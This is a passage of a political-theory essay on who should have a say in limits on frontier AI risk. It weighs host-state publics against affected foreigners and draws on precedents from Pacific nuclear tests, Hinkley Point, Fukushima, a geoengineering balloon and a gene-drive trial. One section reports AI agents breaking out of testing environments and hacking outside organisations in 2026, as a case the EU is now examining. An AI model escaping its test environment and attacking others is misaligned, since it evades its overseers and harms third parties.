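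People can realistically agree to a fair way of setting a limit on risk, even if they would have chosen a different limit themselves. American voters never approved the limit on catastrophic failures in aircraft, but they can vote out the government whose agency enforces it. A Kenyan who thinks an American AI developer is taking too great a risk with Kenyan lives cannot vote out the government that has authority over that developer.

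## The case for asking only the publics of host states

Many people would call that Kenyan's position unjust, but it can also be used to argue for asking only the publics of host states. A citizens' assembly in Nairobi could spend four days on the safety of American AI models, and its recommendations would go to a government with no power over the companies. An assembly in Ohio could send the same recommendations to politicians who need its members' votes. On this view, consulting people in Nairobi only raises expectations that nobody can meet.

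At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. A public's judgement should count where that public can hold the decision-maker to account.
2. Only host states can license, inspect or stop frontier developers, so only their citizens can hold anyone to account for what the developers do.
3. People deliberate well when they share institutions, media and some solidarity, and they share these mainly within states.
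4. Host publics can weigh outsiders' interests for themselves, and governments can bargain over whatever the host publics overlook.
5. So the relevant public for frontier AI risk is the citizens of the host states.

Under this argument, Americans get a say because they have power over their government, whereas the all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone subject to a government's power. The argument doesn't depend on foreigners having less to lose.

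### Accountability to voters

The political theorist Sarah Song (2012) argues in *Why the Demos Should Be Bounded by the State* that accountability favours a fixed demos (the people who rule in a democracy). Representatives have to know in advance whom they represent. If each decision had its own electorate, made up of the people it affected, representatives could not know this, and people would spend most of their political energy arguing about who may vote.

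That is a good reason to keep electorates stable, but it doesn't show that the judgement of people outside them is worth less. Before women had the vote, they couldn't remove the legislators who decided what property they could own, and few people now think the legislators were right not to ask them. Often people's complaint is that they can't hold a decision-maker to account. The premise works better as advice on where a consultation is likely to have some effect.

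Even as practical advice, the case for asking only the publics of host states overstates how much host governments control AI companies. Americans can vote out members of Congress who fail to regulate AI, but so far the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements with the companies.

Miller (2020) offers a more careful defence in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*. He holds that people affected by a decision can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also be consulted, and in a few cases they should have a vote. Job applicants, for example, may care a great deal about the result, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee.

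The example depends on the committee being impartial. If one applicant's brother sat on it, the others would rightly object. A host public has a similar conflict of interest, because it collects much of the wages and tax that a successful developer pays. An unsuccessful applicant also loses only a job they never had, while a Kenyan could lose their life. If Miller's view requires consultation over any interest, it surely does over survival.

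### What counts as hosting

A country can host a developer's headquarters, staff or computers, and each gives its government different powers. A government can order a company headquartered on its territory to stop training a model, wherever the computers are, and prosecute the directors if they refuse. A government that hosts only the data centre can cut off the electricity or seize the machines, but the company may be able to copy the model to another country and continue there.

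Countries that supply the AI industry also have some power over it. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips used for AI, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Taiwan or the Netherlands could slow the whole industry over several years by refusing exports, though neither could inspect a finished model or switch it off. Canada has full legal authority over Cohere, but closing Cohere would barely change the risk to the world. If a public's claim to a say depends on its country's power to stop frontier AI, the Dutch may have a better claim than the Canadians.

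Companies can also move. If a developer shifted its headquarters from San Francisco to Dublin, Irish citizens would be among those asked, although the danger to them would be the same as before. Developers could then choose which publics are asked. A defender can reply that moving thousands of staff is hard and that the United States and China will dominate for years whatever happens to the smaller hosts. That's probably true, but it makes the argument depend on how much power each state has over frontier AI. States have this power to different degrees, and some that host no developers have it too.

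### The European Union's leverage

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but both sell their models in Europe, and since 2 August 2026 that has been enough to give European regulators powers over them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now request information from providers of the most advanced models, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the powers apply wherever a company is based, and that a company can be fined for refusing a request for information.

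The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the dangers covered, which go well beyond faulty products.

The first serious test concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of testing environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office reportedly judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes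 loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act on these incidents because they happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, Europe's leverage is much weaker. A system may well escape control before anyone offers it for sale, and a company that withdraws a model from Europe can keep training and using it in California.

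Getting access has been slow too. Before their new powers began, regulators depended on companies to volunteer it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release but waited five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic also declined an invitation to a hearing in the European Parliament, citing short notice. When an agent escaped and compromised another company's systems, "we learned of it from a corporate blog", said Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, according to The Next Web.

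The EU AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute.

Some other states can also inspect frontier models, though perhaps only host states can stop one from being built. A defender of asking only host publics could widen the relevant public to include everyone whose government has real leverage. Europeans would then be included because developers want their business, but Kenyans would still be left out because their market is small, which is a poor reason to discount anyone's judgement about a risk to their life.

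### Solidarity and shared institutions

Song's case for the state relies heavily on solidarity, meaning that people give some weight to each other's interests for their own sake. People who deliberate must sometimes give up a position they feel strongly about, and they do so more readily if they expect others to do the same for them. Miller adds that influence is more equal over many decisions than in a single vote, because the minority usually loses a single vote, while most people can expect to win fairly often over many. Both arguments favour a lasting group that decides many things together.

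The evidence on size is mixed. Song cites research that found voter turnout was highest in very small countries such as Malta. She also discusses a study by the economist Andrew Rose, in which larger countries did slightly better on a common index of democracy. She distrusts the index, which rated Switzerland fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections.

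Whatever the best size for an electorate, an assembly on AI risk is a much smaller undertaking than a legislature. Its members meet for a few days on one subject and don't have to set one another's taxes for decades. Song objects to giving everyone affected an equal vote, but not to asking for their views. She suggests bringing together random samples of citizens from countries that share a problem, such as Americans and Mexicans discussing trade and migration.

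The premise also doesn't justify asking only the publics of host states. Americans and Chinese share few institutions and very little media, while Kenyans share a good deal with one another. If solidarity makes deliberation work, it makes sense to hold a separate panel in each country, including Kenya.

Organisers have already begun to consult people in more than one country. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports on a Meta forum about chatbots with 1,545 participants, drawn as separate national samples from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents at another forum, according to Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies. These forums suggest that people needn't live near a leading developer to discuss what it should do, though they don't prove that people from different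 countries could agree on a limit for catastrophic risk.

### China as a host state

Chinese citizens can't vote out their government or campaign freely against its AI policy. If a public's judgement counts only where it can hold decision-makers to account, the 1.4 billion people of the second most important host state are excluded. Voters in the democratic host states have no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba, so no public would have a say over Chinese developers.

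Letting the Chinese government speak for the Chinese public would leave no basis for including only the host states. If a government that its citizens can't remove may speak for them, Kenya's elected government has at least as good a claim to speak for Kenyans.

Another option is to hold panels inside China, which has some precedent. In 2005 officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, asked a random sample of residents to deliberate on which public works to fund, and largely followed their ranking. Public works are a safer subject, though, than whether companies the state has promoted should stop training their best models. Organisers would need official permission, and members might reasonably worry about being monitored. A secret ballot would protect them in the final vote but not in the discussion before it.

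Chinese citizens don't control their government, yet it would be strange to conclude that their views on the risk don't matter. The obvious reason they matter is that the risk falls on them, and it also falls on people in countries without any developers.

### Whether those who gain will judge fairly

A host public could make up for excluding foreigners from the decision by caring about them. The philosopher Kit Wellman thinks people can meet their duties to foreigners without giving them votes, and most people have some concern for strangers.

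Wanting to help strangers doesn't guarantee good judgement about what they need. In Fung and Gray's *Autonomy, Affectedness, and Associations* (2024), Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich describe an AIDS programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005 deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but maternal deaths and child mortality had risen. Critics feared that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care. The director of a partner fund conceded that there might have been a "distorting effect", but said the fund didn't finance local health. The people behind the programme were trying to help, not to profit, but they still faced complaints that they had shut Botswana's elected officials out of decisions.

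Host publics do have something to gain, which makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI project will either succeed or kill everyone, and an American expects ten times as much benefit from success as a Kenyan does. Both lose the same thing if it fails. When the risk is small, the highest risk worth taking for each is roughly the benefit divided by the loss, so the American's limit is about ten times the Kenyan's. The American can be rational and well informed and still accept a risk that the Kenyan should refuse.

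Interests can also shape what people regard as normal. Clarissa Hayward, in the same collection, discusses a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools by including 53 suburban districts, which the US Supreme Court rejected in 1974. The Chief Justice appealed to local control of education. Hayward argues that the district boundaries had given suburban homeowners a stake in keeping them, through property values and restricted access to good schools. A resident could sincerely defend the arrangement as self-government without noticing that it disadvantaged others.

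Americans would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else, and the Future of Life Institute's poll found very little American support for unregulated development. So host publics may be quite cautious about extinction, but they have less reason to be cautious about harms that fall mainly abroad, such as job losses among call-centre workers in the Philippines.

Governments are supposed to handle such cases by bargaining with each other. Miller notes that states can negotiate valuable international rules that no public controls directly, and Song suggests treaties in which states agree to limit the harm they do to outsiders, as existing treaties do for military action. But a government needs something to bargain with. The European Union can offer or withhold access to a large market, and China can offer to restrain its own developers. Kenya could appeal to fairness or join a coalition, but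 neither would give it much bargaining power.

### What national panels have discussed

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. It compared the results with control groups of 273 and 67 to separate the effects of deliberation from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. Participants considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The topics were work, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of companies.

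The host-state argument fits Coloradans about as well as it could fit any public, because the law protects consumers in their state and their own legislature can change it. Government Technology reports that the legislature had already postponed enforcement from February to June 2026. But the poll covered predictive systems and not generative ones, so it provides little evidence about views on frontier AI. None of the listed topics concerned people abroad, though it would be unfair to blame the participants for that, since they were given the agenda.

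The organisers of the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had more choice over its members. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and 734 answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery produced the final 40. Among the volunteers, 49% had a university degree, against 44% of all respondents, but the weighting more than corrected this, bringing the share down to 37.5% among the final 40.

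The members met over two weekends in November 2025, heard from experts and two national politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None of the proposals treats people abroad as affected by AI. The word "abroad" appears once, in a proposal to promote a Swiss label for human-made work. Other proposals mention international research and an international legal framework for copyright.

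This silence is stronger evidence than the one in the American poll, because the Swiss members picked their own issues. But it comes from only one assembly, whose members were writing for Swiss authorities and Swiss society. The survey beforehand also gives Song's view some support. In it, 31% said the Swiss government should bear the main responsibility for governing AI and only 7% named international organisations, though 63% were very or extremely worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. People seem to look first to a government they know, even when the most powerful developers are on another continent.

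National exercises can cover international questions if their organisers include them. In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed only Americans, but it told them about concerns over military and criminal uses of AI and said it would explore what the international community might do.

Collective Constitutional AI bore more directly on people abroad. In this 2023 project, about 1,000 Americans supplied principles for an Anthropic model. They voted online on suggested principles and could add their own. Nothing in the task was specific to the United States, and a rule about how a chatbot should discuss religion or give medical advice matters as much to a user in Lagos as to an American.

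Limiting a first experiment to one country was reasonable, if only because the participants could all work in English. But the host-state argument can't justify the choice, because a private company made the decisions and Americans can't vote out its management. The fact that people elsewhere can use the finished product does little to justify it either. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between giving more people access to AI and giving them influence over how it is governed, and foreign users of Claude had only the access.

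### Foreign witnesses, reserved seats and a duty to answer

A host state could keep the final decision and still hear from outsiders, most easily by inviting foreign witnesses. An American assembly on AI risk might spend a morning with a nurse from Lagos and a bank's security chief from Manila before its members deliberate. This would at least have put people abroad on the Swiss agenda. However, the organisers would choose the witnesses, and the witnesses would not be there when the members weighed one concern against another.

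Outsiders could still take part through reserved seats, and Song describes two versions for legislatures. In a 2009 article Miller proposed "external representation", in which representatives of an affected country may speak in another country's legislature but not vote. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter proposed in 1997 that pairs of countries exchange seats, with the right to speak and perhaps to vote on certain issues. An exchange suits neighbours such as Britain and France, which affect each other constantly, but Kenya has little to exchange because it has no comparable power over Americans. Song also warns that powerful states could treat such representatives as tokens, though she thinks the representatives might sway an uninformed or undecided majority.

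Seats in an advisory assembly should be easier to grant to people from abroad than seats in a legislature, because the assembly would not make law. If 20 of 100 members came from abroad, they could challenge claims during the discussion and record their disagreement in the final report. Twenty people could hardly represent the 96% of humanity who live outside the United States, but they would make it much harder for the other members to forget those people.

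A duty to answer foreign objections would burden the host government most. Before allowing a dangerous project to go ahead, the government would have to publish each serious objection and its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. American regulators already do something similar when they make rules. Anyone, including foreigners, may comment on a draft, and the agency must respond to the significant points. But while the federal government relies on voluntary agreements for frontier AI, there is no draft rule to comment on. The European Commission's complaint tool is for reporting alleged breaches of the AI Act, so it wouldn't cover a Kenyan's objection that the risk is too high even when the company has obeyed every law.

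## What distant populations could say in past technology decisions

Kenyans would have precedents for objecting to a danger that a foreign government had accepted for them. Since the 1950s, people outside the deciding country have petitioned, sued, complained under treaties, appointed their own scientists and written open letters. They have usually received some kind of answer but have seldom changed the decision.

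### Nuclear tests in the Pacific

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Before the first, it asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars". From 1947 it governed the islands as a United Nations trust territory, so it had a duty to protect the health of the Marshallese while it was testing bombs there (UN human rights office, *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment*, 2024).

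On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb. Fallout drifted over several inhabited atolls, where children reportedly played in the snow-like debris. The Americans evacuated Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrōk two to three days later. They knew that people who stayed on Ailuk would receive more radiation than the permissible limit, but they never evacuated it because "the effort required" seemed "too great" for the health risk.

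Seven weeks after the explosion, Marshallese leaders wrote to the UN. The United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) opens by saying that the signatories were not rejecting American rule, then asks for the tests to stop at once. If the tests were absolutely necessary, it asks for evacuation beforehand, safety lessons, money for people who had to move, and training for medical staff. It notes that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much danger if they had known not to drink the water after the dust settled.

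The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, a body of twelve states that included the United States. While it was pending, the Americans exploded another bomb. In July the Council voted on three draft resolutions, and a State Department official recorded the results (Gerig, in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*). A Soviet draft calling for an end to the tests lost by nine votes to one. An Indian draft to ask the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal lost by seven to two. The Council then adopted a draft from Belgium, France and Britain by nine to three. A British minister told Parliament that this resolution recommended that if the United States considered further tests necessary for world peace and security, it should make sure that no inhabitants were endangered again (Hansard, 1954).

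The Council granted the islanders' second request and refused their first. The United States accepted the recommendation on precautions, according to Hansard, but continued to decide for itself whether to test. A second petition in 1956 had the same result. The United States then conducted 49 more tests in the islands.

Compensation came decades later, under an agreement that took effect in 1986. It settled all claims, "past, present and future", and the United States set up a trust fund of $150 million. The two governments fixed the size of the fund before a claims tribunal, created the following year, had assessed any claims. The tribunal later put the injuries and damage at more than $2.3 billion. BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands* reports that the tribunal ran out of money in 2009, and OHCHR found that no claimant had received full payment.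 The United States puts its total payments to the affected communities at about $850 million. American courts dismissed further claims because the agreement ruled them out, and Congress has never acted on the Marshall Islands' 2000 request for more money.

Australia and New Zealand were among the seven states that voted in 1954 against asking the International Court of Justice about American nuclear tests. In May 1973, both asked the same court to stop French tests. France had been testing in the atmosphere over French Polynesia since 1966, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia said fallout had landed on its territory. France replied that the amounts were negligible, denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to take part.

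In June 1973 the International Court of Justice ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia or New Zealand. France carried out two more series of tests anyway, but in 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the court held that these public statements legally bound France, even though no other state had formally accepted them. Because Australia had therefore got what it wanted, the court closed the case without ruling on whether the tests had been lawful. It awarded no damages because Australia had not asked for any. The court decided the parallel *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* by nine votes to six.

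It's hard to tell how much the lawsuit influenced the change. France said its weapons programme had reached a stage at which it could test underground, which may have been true regardless. The proceedings did turn a change of plan into a legal obligation, but they did nothing for the people who lived nearest. Only states can bring cases before the court, and the state that represented French Polynesians was France, which kept testing underground in their islands until 1996.

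### Hinkley Point and the right to be told

Two European treaties are meant to give people a say before a neighbouring country builds something dangerous. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a project that is likely to cause significant harm across a border must notify the countries at risk and let people there comment. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and challenge them, whatever their nationality. Committees under the treaties examine complaints.

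Britain tested both treaties when it approved two reactors at Hinkley Point C, on the Bristol Channel, 150 miles from the Irish coast. Energy Voice reported that Britain had not notified countries that fallout from an accident might reach, and that the Espoo committee told Britain it should have notified them, however unlikely an accident was.

In 2016, after a complaint by the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment, the committee found that Britain had broken its obligations, according to Phoblacht's *Britain’s failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016). The member states were expected to confirm the finding at a meeting in Minsk a year later. The plant was one of three contested nuclear cases at that meeting, but the member states endorsed no decisions there (EUObserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests*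 (2017)).

Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a member of the German parliament, brought the Aarhus complaint alone, as a private citizen, according to Landmark Chambers' *Rivers, rights of way and nuclear power stations*. She argued that Britain had discriminated against Germans by giving them no opportunity to take part in the environmental assessment. The committee agreed with her in June 2017, four years after she complained. By then construction had begun, and the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* judged the ruling very unlikely to affect the project.

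Kotting-Uhl won only a chance to discuss the plant. In July 2017 Britain sent Germany the UK government's *Hinkley Point C Espoo Transboundary Consultation* (2017), a list of links to documents for "further dialogue" with the states that had requested it. It chiefly recommended reading a non-technical summary of the plant's expected effects. An Irish minister told parliament that Ireland was not a party to the Aarhus proceedings and had no role in affirming the findings (Oireachtas (2017)). Neither treaty gives foreigners a veto, so Britain could have consulted everyone properly and built the same plant. But comments can influence a design or a site only if they come before it is chosen.

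### Fukushima's water and the Forum's own scientists

The 2011 tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and contaminated water then filled about a thousand tanks on the site. In April 2021 Japan announced that it would treat the water and release it into the Pacific, starting in 2023 and continuing for up to 40 years. The treatment removes most radioactive substances but not carbon-14 or tritium, a form of hydrogen. The plant's operator, TEPCO, proposed diluting the water to 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre, roughly a seventh of the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water.

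The Pacific Islands Forum, a bloc of 18 nations, feared that Japan's release of treated Fukushima water into the Pacific would harm its fisheries, among other things. In its first response, the Forum asked Japan to wait for further consultation and an independent expert review (Scoop's *Statement On Japan Decision To Release Fukushima Treated Water Into Pacific*). Japan offered closed briefings, and the third took place in September 2021 (Scoop's *Pacific Forum Members Hold Third Briefing With Japan* (2021)).

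The Forum also appointed five scientists of its own, and they added an option, which people receiving a briefing can rarely do. In *Minimizing Harm*, Makhijani, Dalnoki Veress and colleagues (2023) proposed using the treated water to make concrete instead of releasing it. In a reply from the Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel (2023), four of the panel's members also pressed Japan on whether the release was justified at all. Under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance, justification is a separate question from whether the dose is low. Even a safe release can be hard to justify to people who get nothing from it, particularly if there is another way to deal with the water.

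Members of the panel took different public positions. Tony Hooker, who had signed the concrete proposal, told journalists that Japan's plan was safe. He said he would not drink the water, but only because it was seawater (Islands Business' *Japan’s Fukushima wastewater plan is safe, says expert on Pacific islands panel*). He could consistently think that the release was safe and that concrete was better, but his remark helped Japan's public case.

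After a two-year review, the IAEA concluded in July 2023 that the release met international standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact". ThePrint reported that the Forum's chair, Mark Brown of the Cook Islands, responded that if the water was safe, Japan should be allowed to discharge it. Australia, a Forum member, accepted the IAEA's report in a statement from its foreign ministry, DFAT. Japan began the release in August 2023, the year it had originally announced. Eleven months later, Japan and the Pacific leaders reached a consensus on how to address the discharge, according to *Pacific leaders, Japan agree on Fukushima radioactive water discharge* (2024). PINA, a Pacific news service, reports that the Forum's foreign ministers agreed to reinstate the panel, with an emphasis on the region's ability to monitor the ocean.

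The experts therefore didn't stop or delay the release, but they may have helped the island governments by letting them check for themselves a claim they had at first been asked to take on trust. The release alone doesn't make that work a failure. If the IAEA was right, Japan's decision was reasonable but made with too little regard for its neighbours.

### A balloon over Kiruna

SCoPEx was a Harvard project on solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet with reflective particles. Its researchers planned a balloon flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. According to the Keutsch Group, which ran the project, the flight would have tested the equipment and released no particles. It posed no physical risk to people on the ground beyond the ordinary risks of a balloon.

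Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and neighbouring Russia. Oksanen (2023), in *Dimming the midnight sun*, writes that the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations, took a public position once it found out about the flight. In February 2021, the Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee, objecting to the technology the flight would serve, which they said carried risks of catastrophic consequences (*Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*). A second letter, to three Swedish ministers, stressed that the launch company, the Swedish Space Corporation, was state-owned (*Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight*).

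At the end of March, the Space Corporation and Harvard decided not to fly that year. *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports that the researchers, who had planned to consult the public once tests with particles began, now promised to do so before any test. The Council was not satisfied and later asked Harvard to shut the project down (Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*). Harvard ended it in 2024 without a flight.

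An open letter with no legal force achieved more in five weeks than the Aarhus complaint did in four years. The project had an advisory committee whose job was to consider such objections, the launch company answered to a government, and the university team had good reason to care about its reputation because it was studying a controversial idea. Postponing one balloon flight was also a minor setback for them.

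Still, the objection raises a problem about who may refuse. The University of Eastern Finland's *Sami Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment* treats the dispute as partly one about consent. The Sámi have a strong claim over what happens on their land, but no special claim to decide whether humanity learns how solar geoengineering works. A farmer in Bangladesh, whom nobody consulted, might gain or lose more from it than anyone in Kiruna. In effect, the people near the launch site decided a question that concerned everyone, because only they had something concrete to object to.

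### Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Target Malaria, a research project funded by the Gates Foundation, hopes to use gene drives to reduce the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The project was proceeding in stages in Burkina Faso, and the mosquitoes it released there in August 2025 did not carry a gene drive. They were males, which don't bite, and had been modified to have mostly male offspring.

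The project had more permission than any other in this history. Two national agencies, one for biosafety and one for environmental assessment, approved the release in July 2025, and so did a research ethics committee. Target Malaria (2025) says it also had the agreement of the communities at its field sites. This consent was collective. Individual consent would have been hard to arrange, because a mosquito can fly into the house of someone who refused. But collective consent depends on who speaks for the village, and the release still affects residents who disagree.

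On 11 August researchers released 16,000 genetically modified male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan (ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025)). A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities, and on 22 August the government halted all its work. The research ministry announced that it would destroy the remaining samples, according to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). A Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release.

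Burkina Faso's government cited a lack of public support when it halted the gene drive project. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, describes a disinformation campaign that led to a raid on the laboratory. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) places the halt among other moves by the country's military rulers against non-governmental organisations. The decision may have followed public opinion, manufactured opinion, or the government's own interest in confronting a foreign foundation. The project had needed local agreement to start, but the villagers who agreed to the release could not keep it going, because the state could overrule them within a fortnight.

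A gene drive release would pose a harder problem, because mosquitoes carrying the drive could spread into Mali or Ghana, and the residents of Souroukoudingan could not agree to that on behalf of people in those countries.

### Which channels changed a decision

| Channel | Who used it | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An Irish organisation and a German citizen complained that Britain had not given it | Britain opened a dialogue after construction had begun, and the plant went ahead |
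| Comment | Marshallese leaders and residents by petition, Pacific governments in briefings, the Saami Council by letter | The United States promised precautions but kept testing. Japan kept to its plan. Harvard and the Space Corporation cancelled the flight |
| Standing before a court or treaty committee | The governments of Australia and New Zealand, and a German citizen | France's promise to end atmospheric tests became binding. The ruling against Britain did not affect the plant |
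| Independent expertise | Pacific governments | It produced an alternative to the release, which Japan did not adopt |
| Consent or veto | Burkinabe villages, then the Burkinabe government | The villages allowed the release and the government ended the project |
| Compensation | Marshallese residents, through a tribunal | Partial payment, decades after the tests |

What the decision-makers stood to lose by giving way explains more of this than the formal strength of a channel, which explains little. The International Court had the most authority of any body involved, yet France ignored its interim order for two summers. Harvard lost a test flight, France had underground testing almost ready, and Burkina Faso's government gave up a project that foreigners were paying for. By contrast, the United States told the Trusteeship Council that it controlled no other place where certain tests would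 be less dangerous, TEPCO said it was running out of room for tanks, and construction had already begun at Hinkley Point. A handful of well-known disputes can't establish a general rule, but they give little reason to expect that a right to comment alone would stop a project on which a government or company had staked a great deal.

Residents also did worst when they acted without a government or an established organisation. The Marshallese had a congress and capable leaders but no state of their own, and the country they complained about had a seat on the body that heard their complaints. Australians, by contrast, had a government that could sue. The main exception is the success of the Saami Council, which had experience of speaking to ministries and universities. An organisation that speaks for others can misrepresent them, and none of these channels checked whether the people most exposed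 agreed with whoever spoke for them.

### Frontier AI without a site, a measured hazard or a named group

Opponents of the Mururoa nuclear tests knew where the tests took place, but a frontier AI model has no comparable location. Its developer's offices and computers can be in different countries, and a copy would be just as dangerous anywhere. Planning authorities review data centres mainly for their buildings, noise and use of power and water, which are unrelated to what the model can do. The Espoo Convention has the same limitation. It covers a list of physical projects, such as reactors and refineries, and requires a country to notify others if harm from a project might reach them across a border.

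The hazard from frontier AI is also harder to measure. Japan and its critics disagreed about the release, but they could argue over the same tritium figure in becquerels per litre, which an outside laboratory can measure. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a training run will end in disaster. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The designers of Castle Bravo expected a much smaller explosion than the one they got, and the Marshallese petitioners feared "another miscalculation". The Saami Council objected to a flight with no measurable hazard because of the technology it would lead to. That is much closer to the usual complaint about frontier AI, in which each new model may be harmless but critics fear what later ones could do.

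Every successful objector in these cases belonged to a group that existed before the dispute and already had someone to write on its behalf. Some AI harms fall on such groups. Call-centre workers in Manila can have a union, and a company whose systems an escaped AI agent has attacked knows that it is a victim. An extinction risk, however, falls on everybody. The all-affected principle gives each person a claim to a say in it, but no council or lawyer represents everybody, and most people don't know that a decision is being made.

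Some of the channels would still carry over with changes. Notice could depend on what a model can do instead of where it is. For example, a developer that finds a model has reached the developer's own threshold for dangerous cyber abilities could be required to tell all governments, not only its own, within a set time. One lesson of the Hinkley Point findings is that a low probability of harm does not justify failing to notify. Another is that notice has to arrive before the project is under way, which for AI would mean before a large training run or a release.

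A panel like the Forum's would suit countries with no developer of their own, since small states can share five scientists more easily than each can hire five. But the panel would need access to the models, and a developer can withhold an unreleased model, whereas oceanographers can sample seawater without TEPCO's permission. Courts look less promising. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court, so Kenya could usually sue them there only with their agreement or under a treaty that provides for it. The rule that made France's announcement binding applies to states, so a chief executive's promise to slow down creates no such obligation.

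A national halt like Burkina Faso's would help least against the most serious AI risks. Burkina Faso's government could act on the mosquitoes because they were in its own territory, but a Kenyan ban would not stop a training run in Texas.

Exposed people who were alive during these disputes could at least object, but later generations could not. Plutonium-239 from the Marshall Islands tests loses half its radioactivity in about 24,000 years, and nearly everyone who will ever live near it had yet to be born when the Trusteeship Council voted.

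## Whether future generations can be part of the public

The argument for giving people not yet born a say is short:

1. Decisions about catastrophic risk affect people who will live later.
2. Anyone whom a decision seriously affects has a claim to a say in it, which is the all-affected principle.
3. So later people have a claim to a say in decisions about catastrophic risk.

The first premise looks obvious, since an engineered disease that never died out would go on killing people for centuries. Zwarthoed (2018) supports the second in *Political Representation of Future Generations* by pointing to earlier exclusions. Few people now defend keeping women, Black people or Jews out of politics, and part of the injustice was that others made decisions that deeply affected them. Excluding people because they will be born later looks similarly arbitrary. It is also easy, because, as the UN's Brundtland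 Report put it in 1987, "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power".

Zwarthoed separates this democratic argument from one about justice. If the aim is justice between generations, representatives are only a way to get later people a fair share of resources and safety, and an advisory committee that achieved the same result would be just as good. Under the democratic argument, later people are also entitled to a share of power. Fritsch reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*. Because rulers and ruled take turns in a democracy, Fritsch argues, the living owe later generations a fair turn. An irreversible disaster would deprive them of it.

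All this fits awkwardly with the idea of a relevant public whose judgement should count. People who don't exist yet may have interests, but they haven't judged anything, so the only judgement available is that of a living person who claims to know what would be good for them.

### Proxies whom nobody can dismiss

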